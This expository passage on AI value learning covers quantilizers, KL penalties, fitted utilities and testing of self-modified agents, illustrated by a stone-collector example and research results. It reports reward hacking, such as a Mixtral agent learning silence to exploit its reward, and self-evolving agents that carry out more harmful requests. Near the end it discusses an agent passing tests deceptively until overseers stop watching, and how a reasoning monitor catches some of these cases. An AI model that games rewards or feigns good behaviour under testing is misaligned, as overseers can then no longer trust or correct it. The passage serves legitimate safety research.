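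A quantilizer can also become less safe when it makes many decisions. Suppose harm comes only from one particular combination of ten choices. An agent that quantilizes each choice separately with $q = 0.5$ can make that combination $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Quantilizing whole plans limits the factor to 2, but the agent then has to rank whole plans. *Embedded Agency* also points out that a quantilizer has no particular reason to remain one when it rewrites itself, which matters for an agent that has just modified itself and may do so again.

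Carey found that a quantilizer has the best guaranteed performance when the part the utility function leaves out can be very bad but not very good. If the omitted part can be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad, only exact imitation has any guarantee, because a quantilizer may lose hidden benefits of the ordinary actions. The collector's errors are in both directions, since any weight that overvalues the glass also undervalues the lattice.

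In Carey's experiments, agents learned from people's play in three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. In one, a robot meant to hop forwards was rewarded for leaning forwards, and an agent trained to maximise this reward leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers beat the maximisers in all three tasks. The quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ did much better than plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks.

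### Penalties for departing from an imitated policy

Instead of sampling from a base distribution, an agent can maximise its fitted reward minus a penalty for acting differently from an earlier policy. Developers have often trained language models in this way. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a single choice is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, b) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{b(a)},$$

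where $\pi$ is the agent's new policy and $b$ is the earlier one. The unit is the nat. Always taking an action that the earlier policy took 1% of the time costs $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats. If the earlier policy never took the action, the cost is infinite, so a penalty based on the collector's exact past behaviour rules out D and E just as a quantilizer does.

In practice, $b$ is usually a model that has learned to imitate the trusted behaviour, and such a model gives some probability to things the demonstrator would never do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how an agent can exploit this. Suppose the earlier collector would never have taken cut glass, but an imitator gives it a 1% chance. The imitator is still a good model, since the collector's behaviour diverges from it by only 0.01 nats. But an agent that copies the imitator exactly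 incurs no penalty, even though its divergence from the real collector is infinite.

The problem is worst in new situations. A careful imitator has to allow for many things the demonstrator might do after an event that has never happened before. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal Bayesian imitator that entertains every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator and gives shorter programs a higher prior probability. For each hypothesis, there is a variant that makes the same predictions until some new event $N$ occurs, then predicts that the demonstrator will switch to a policy that does almost as well as possible by the agent's utility function $U$. The extra length of the variant's program is at most

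$$\Delta = d + K(U) + K(N) + K(v\xi) \ \text{bits}.$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes something, $v$ is the value the policy must exceed, $\xi$ is the imitator's probability for the history so far, and $d$ is a small constant.

Before $N$ occurs, no data can distinguish a hypothesis from its variant. The variants therefore keep at least a fraction $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's total belief, and the agent can adopt the policy they predict while diverging from the imitator by at most $\Delta$ bits. If $U$ and $N$ are simple to describe, this limit is small, even though it covers the rest of the agent's life. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that their number shrinks extremely slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite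 enormous datasets.

For Armstrong's agent, learning the new physics is such an event. Suppose an imitator of the earlier collector thinks there is a 1% chance that, on learning chemistry, the collector would start taking glass and never stop. The changed agent can then take glass every day for a total penalty of 4.6 nats. The whole penalty falls on the first day, because once one piece of glass has been taken, the imitator expects more to follow. A developer who looked only at the average penalty per day would see it shrink towards zero.

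Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. Their agent played a teacher talking to a student, and its reward depended on how positive another program rated the student's replies. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the imitator that the agent had to stay close to. The agent had a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats of divergence from the imitator for a whole conversation.

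With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward each time. The first few silences used much of the agent's budget, but later ones used little. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently. A separate language model judged the original Mixtral the better teacher in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat agent and 85% of those with the 10-nat agent. Longer conversations didn't make the silences less frequent.

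A policy 10 nats from real conversations could always do something that happens in only one of every 22,000 of them. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers stay silent even that often, so the agent had probably moved further from real teachers than from the model of them. Silence is simple, but not because it earns a high reward, so the experiment leaves one step of the argument untested. The theorem is about an ideal imitator that nobody can build.

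They propose a more pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis assigns to it. If the true demonstrator is among those hypotheses, an agent that stays close to this imitator stays at least as close to the demonstrator. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. Cohen and colleagues describe the principle as "Don't do anything I might never do". Nobody yet knows how to approximate such an imitator efficiently. For the collector, lattice gets a probability of zero, because under some plausible hypothesis the earlier agent would never have touched the press. The agent can then only choose among its old options or ask for help, and there may be nobody to answer.

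KL penalties can also fail because of errors in the reward, even when the earlier policy is exactly right. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies fitted rewards whose error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values aren't very rare. The agent can then raise its average reward without limit, for almost no penalty and with no gain in true value, by occasionally producing an enormous error. If the error and the true value are independent and both have light tails, and true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty lets true value grow without limit.

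Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested mostly looked light-tailed. In one case, using the highest-scoring string they found 1% of the time would have required 13 nats and raised the average reward by only 0.03. But they think errors and true value are probably not independent in practice. In the collector's case, lattice and sparkle determine both the error and the true value.

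Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all leading language models used a KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that this is no longer so and cites GLM-4.5 and Olmo, whose developers left the penalty out. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) suggests that the need for a penalty depends on the reward. In its experiment, a policy trained on an ordinary learned reward did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but a policy trained on a reward model adjusted to be pessimistic did better without the penalty. An agent with a pessimistic reward can depart from its past behaviour when a new option scores higher even on a low estimate. For the collector, the stone with equal lattice and sparkle is such an option, because every linear fit gives it a value of 5.45, compared with 3 for A.

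## Testing the changed agent against the earlier one

Suppose the collector has settled on a weight, and a tester wants to know whether it still behaves as it did before. The obvious check is to repeat the old decisions. The tester hides the press and the cut glass, offers A, B and C again, and sees whether the collector takes A.

An agent that fails this check has gone wrong. If it takes C, for example, it may have adopted the reversed utility, which fits the past choices only when paired with a planner that picks the worst option. But passing proves little, because the agent chose its utility to fit these same decisions. Every weight from 0 to 1 passes, and so does the habit-keeping utility.

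Even a replay needs some care if the earlier agent made mistakes. An exact copy of the Boltzmann-rational collector with $\beta = 1$ would repeat the original's pick only about half the time, since the chance that both take the same stone is

$$0.67^2 + 0.24^2 + 0.09^2 \approx 0.51.$$

The tester should therefore compare how often the two agents take each option, instead of counting matches.

### Holding back part of the record

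Predicting choices that weren't used to fit a utility is a harder test, and it identifies utilities that only reproduce the record. For example, a function that gives 1 to each particular stone the collector once took, and 0 to everything else, fits those choices perfectly but can't predict what the collector will do with stones outside the record.

The reliability of the test depends on how the record is split. If the same choice occurs many times, a random split puts copies of it on both sides, and a memorised utility still passes. When Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of language models in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, they guarded against this by keeping all repetitions of a scenario on the same side of the split. In another part of the study, they held back one whole type of choice task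 at a time. In a stricter version, they also removed any remaining choice with the same payoffs as one in the held-back task.

For the collector, no split of the natural stones helps, because every weight predicts all of them. It is better to hold back whatever the earlier agent did after its own last discovery. If it came across quartz only in its final year, the tester fits the utility to the years before that and predicts the choices involving quartz. This resembles the real task, since the earlier agent was then choosing among options it had just learned about. If the fits give different predictions about the quartz, as they would here, the tester learns that the earlier years weren't enough. The final fit should then include the quartz.

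### Whether fitted utilities predict behaviour in new settings

Language models offer a way to try this out, because researchers can question them thousands of times and then watch them do something else. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, described 500 possible states of the world in short texts, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They treated the utility of each outcome as a draw from a normal distribution with its own mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The chance that a model prefers $x$ to $y$ then depends on how far apart the two means are, compared with the spread of the draws:

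$$d = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}, \qquad \Pr(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi(d).$$

$\Phi(d)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $d$. For example, if the mean for $x$ is higher by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the probability of preferring $x$ is 84%.

The fitted utilities predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models' choices. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting in a certain museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

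This method gives each outcome its own number, so it can predict a new pairing of two familiar outcomes but can't score a new outcome. It can therefore be highly accurate on held-back pairs and still give no information about new options. The models also only stated what they would prefer. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, and still found stable preferences. Most of the models picked the shorter version of a task more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. A record of real choices like these is closer to what Armstrong's agent would have.

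Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models in the same way as Mazeika and colleagues. On average, the utilities predicted 94.4% of held-back choices. The researchers then put the models in a different kind of situation, asking them to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome, which the model had ranked high in some cases and low in others.

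An agent that maximised the fitted utility would work harder for the outcome it ranked higher. But judges who couldn't see the promised outcome preferred the entry written for the high-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could have done better, because simply urging them to make an effort produced the preferred entry 76.8% of the time. The sponsor's promise did affect their work, which was worse when the promised outcome was harmful than when nothing was promised.

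Preferences seem to predict behaviour better when the behaviour is similar to the choices used to measure them. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) measured how five models ranked 72 possible donation recipients. When users asked where to give money, the models' advice followed those rankings closely, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. The models also refused more often when asked about recipients they ranked low. On a reading test in which correct answers would earn money for a recipient, two models did slightly better for recipients they liked, one showed the opposite pattern and two showed no clear effect. On longer tasks that required tools, Slama and colleagues found no evidence that preferences mattered.

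Abels and colleagues had more success with a utility built from attributes. Three models played games in which they could contribute to a shared fund, pay to avert a shared disaster, or draw on a shared resource. The utility was a weighted combination of the player's own payoff, its partner's payoff, the gap between them and the effect on the environment. A utility and behaviour model fitted to one game still had some power to predict choices in the others. Utilities fitted to a separate set of 15 preference tests, ten established and five new, did not consistently predict play in the games. The models seemed to put more weight on their partners and the environment in those tests than in the games.

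The same four attributes mattered in every game, and the games made them conflict, so a model's choices showed how it traded one against another. The stone collector's past choices do not show this, because lattice and sparkle never conflicted in natural stones. A new ontology may also add attributes that none of those choices involved.

New knowledge can also change the goal that an agent appears to have. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four models to diagnose patients as ill or healthy or to defer the decision. From each model's decisions and its stated probabilities of illness, they estimated the penalties it attached to a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. They then gave the models the true probabilities and predicted how much their decisions would improve if those penalties stayed the same. Predicted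 and actual improvement were negatively correlated (−0.26). When the researchers re-estimated the penalties from the new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.75, although this comparison favors the new estimates because they were fitted to the same decisions they were used to explain.

The models deferred less when the prompt included a probability, as if the penalty for deferring had grown. This happened even when the prompt only repeated the probability that the model had given earlier. So the models' apparent goal could change without their learning anything new. For Armstrong's proposal, this means that a utility fitted to an agent's choices before a discovery might fail to predict its choices afterward, even among familiar options.

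An agent built to maximise its fitted utility won't have the gap that Zhou and Ackerman found, because that utility controls everything it does. But if the earlier agent was a language model, its past choices may show only how it answered one kind of question, not what guided the rest of its behaviour.

### Adding the new options in stages

A tester can also add the new options one at a time, since adding several at once may make it unclear which one caused a switch. If the agent switches from one old option to another after an addition, it violates Sen's property alpha, so something other than its option set must have changed.

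Suppose the tester limits the press to small lumps of pure lattice and gradually allows larger ones. A collector with weight $w$ switches from A to a lump of size $x$ when $wx > 3$, or when the size exceeds $3/w$. It switches from A to cut glass when the sparkle exceeds $3/(1-w)$. The press can make at most 10 units of lattice, and the glass has at most 12 units of sparkle.

| Adopted weight $w$ | Leaves A for lattice above | Leaves A for glass above | Choice from all five options |
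|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | never | D |
| 0.8 | 3.75 | never | D |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | E |
| 0.2 | never | 3.75 | E |

The tester can work out the weight from the point at which the collector switches, without inspecting the collector's internals. But small trials may not reveal the change. If the weight is 0.5 and the tester stops at lumps of 5 units, the collector takes A every time and appears unchanged. Real systems can switch just as suddenly, as the traffic controller did when its network passed a certain size.

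Before each stage, the tester should work out which option each remaining fit predicts. If the predictions all agree, the trial can expose a fault in the agent or show that the whole family of fits is wrong. For example, no linear fit predicts A when all five options are available, so a collector that still takes A either has some other utility or hasn't noticed the new options. If the predictions differ, the trial shows which of the fits the agent has adopted. Most trials should be of this second kind. For the collector, that means offering lattice against glass rather than another hundred natural stones.

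These trials measure the changed agent's weight but not the earlier agent's. A collector that switches to lattice at exactly 3 units now cares only about lattice. Finding out whether it did before requires the other evidence, such as its wider goals or an old choice involving quartz.

### Running the two agents side by side

If a copy of the earlier agent still exists, the tester can give both agents the same new tasks. The earlier collector would bring home a natural stone, and the changed one would bring home glass. This shows that the agents differ, but not whether the change is a mistake. To judge that, the tester needs a standard that doesn't come from either agent.

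*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) supplied such a standard for language-model agents that rewrite parts of themselves. It has 48 sequences of ten tasks, in which the agent is a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, health records and finances. During the first five tasks, the agent could rewrite its standing instructions, how it handled its memory, or its tools, depending on the sequence. The researchers then froze the agent and gave five new tasks to both it and a copy that had never changed. Other language models judged whether each agent had completed the task and whether it had acted safely, for instance by not passing on private information that the task didn't require.

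The comparison covered 720 paired tests across three language models. The agents that had changed themselves completed 47.2% of the tasks, compared with 35.7% for the unchanged copies. They also had safety failures in 316 of the tests (43.9%), while the unchanged copies had none. One agent had written a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default.

Das and colleagues searched for failures, so these figures are not base rates. They started with tests that an unchanged agent had passed, then rewrote each one up to five times, looking for a version that only the changed agent would fail. The zero therefore results largely from how they chose the tests. Across all the versions they tried, the changed agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unchanged ones failed 833 (24%). This comparison is fairer, though it still comes from tasks designed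 to provoke failure. Only the changed agent failed in 514 cases, and only the unchanged one failed in 242, so a single pair of runs would often have made the unchanged agent look worse.

Agents may become less safe even if nobody selects the tests in this way. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work through three rounds of ordinary software problems and save the strategies it learned. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the same underlying language model and the saved strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4%, and it produced working harmful code for 20.6% of requests, up from 0.6%.

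In another of their experiments, agents received a short history of past cases and how well each had turned out. A medical agent whose history favoured reassurance told a user with a gunshot wound to take deep breaths. The agent had found a rule that matched its past successes and applied it to a case that the history didn't cover. A changed agent that adopts the wrong fitted utility makes the same mistake. The researchers wrote these histories themselves, so the experiment shows that this mistake can happen, but not how often an agent's own history would lead to it.

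Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested seven language models that stored lessons from harmless tasks only. On all three safety benchmarks, every model carried out more harmful requests after storing the lessons. On a benchmark for agents that use a web browser, for example, the share of harmful requests carried out rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

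Zhao and colleagues replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length to test whether a longer prompt had distracted the models. In one version of the experiment, GPT-4o kept adding lessons as it worked, and its rate rose from 37% to 51%. With the extra instructions instead, the rate was only 38%. Retrieving more lessons at once made the agents less safe. Adding lessons about refusing harmful requests helped, but the agents then also refused harmless ones.

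### New abilities or a change of aim

None of these researchers fitted a utility to an agent's earlier choices, so their results don't test Armstrong's method. The agents' options also weren't the only thing that changed. A stored lesson can teach an agent to do something it couldn't do before, but it can also make the agent more inclined to act at all.

Shao and colleagues' coding agent probably changed in the second way. It could refuse a harmful request or try to fulfil it both before and after it saved its strategies. Its behaviour resembles that of a collector that moves from A to B after learning about the press. A larger option set can't explain such a change if the agent's utility and beliefs stay fixed.

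Zhao and colleagues inspected cases in which a stored lesson had turned an agent's safe response into an unsafe one. On a benchmark of household tasks, between 18% and 39% of these cases, depending on the model, occurred mainly because the lesson taught the agent to write its commands in the right format. Without the lesson, the agent had been safe only because it couldn't complete the task. A tester who saw only the higher rate of harm might conclude that the agent's goal had changed, when in these cases the agent had become more competent.

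Removing the new options helps to separate the two explanations. If the collector goes back to A when someone locks up the press and the glass, its new options are enough to explain the difference, but not if it takes B. Das and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't trace a failure to a particular tool or instruction. Doing so would require a copy of the changed agent that lacks only that item.

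### Whether careful testing can settle the matter

All these tests rely on the agent continuing to behave as it did during them. The philosopher John Danaher raised an objection to predictions of AI catastrophe that relies on the same assumption. According to this objection, engineers who rigorously test an AI in a constrained environment before releasing it should be able to make sure that it is friendly.

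Yudkowsky replied that random draws from one barrel support statistical conclusions about later draws from the same barrel, but not about draws from a different one. If an agent passes 3,000 independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than 0.1% of trials of that kind. But even if the collector chose correctly among natural stones a million times, we wouldn't know whether it would take the lattice or the glass.

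Taken to its extreme, this argument would rule out learning anything from experience, since tomorrow's electrons also come from a different barrel than yesterday's. Yudkowsky accepts that we need a specific reason to think two barrels differ. An agent's new options are such a reason, because its best plan may now be one it couldn't carry out during the tests. He expresses this with inequalities about wider sets of policies.

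Danaher's position is stronger than the barrel image suggests, because testers can often choose which situations to test. They can set up the press in a locked workshop, offer the collector all five options and watch what the collector does, which tests the choice that worries them. But they can't include options that nobody has discovered yet, and an agent that goes on learning will soon find some. Zhao and colleagues repeated their safety tests after every 20 steps of learning. The rate of harmful behaviour rose early and stayed high, so an agent that passed before it started learning could fail soon afterwards.

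A test is much less informative if the agent is trying to pass it. Yudkowsky compares this to testing a stranger who promises you a billion dollars on Wednesday, through a deal that would let him steal ten billion from you if he were a con man. Asking him for five-dollar bills on Tuesday doesn't help, because a con man would hand them over as readily as an honest man.

Danaher thought that accepting this argument had a serious drawback, since no amount of evidence could then rule out a later betrayal. He compared it to the religious argument that the apparent evil in the world might secretly serve a good purpose. Yudkowsky agreed that observing an AI's short-term behaviour could never rule out betrayal, but he rejected the comparison because it is much easier to see why a con man would act friendly than what good purpose malaria might serve.

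If Armstrong's agent is checking its own fitted utility, it has nobody to deceive. But if programmers run the tests and would rewrite its goal after a bad result, then by the argument that agents protect their goals, it has a reason to choose natural stones until the programmers stop watching. Danaher's objection is therefore strongest for an agent that isn't trying to pass the tests, and it applies only to options that the testers can offer.

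Yudkowsky concluded that the evidence must come from something other than outward behaviour, such as a permanent log of the AI's thoughts that would record its first intention to hide them. Das and colleagues tried a simple form of this by having a program check one of their models' written reasoning for unresolved risks. The program caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of harmful outputs when the agent had rewritten its instructions or memory, but only 55% when it had rewritten its tools, because an agent's reasoning about using a tool can be harmless even when the tool is unsafe.
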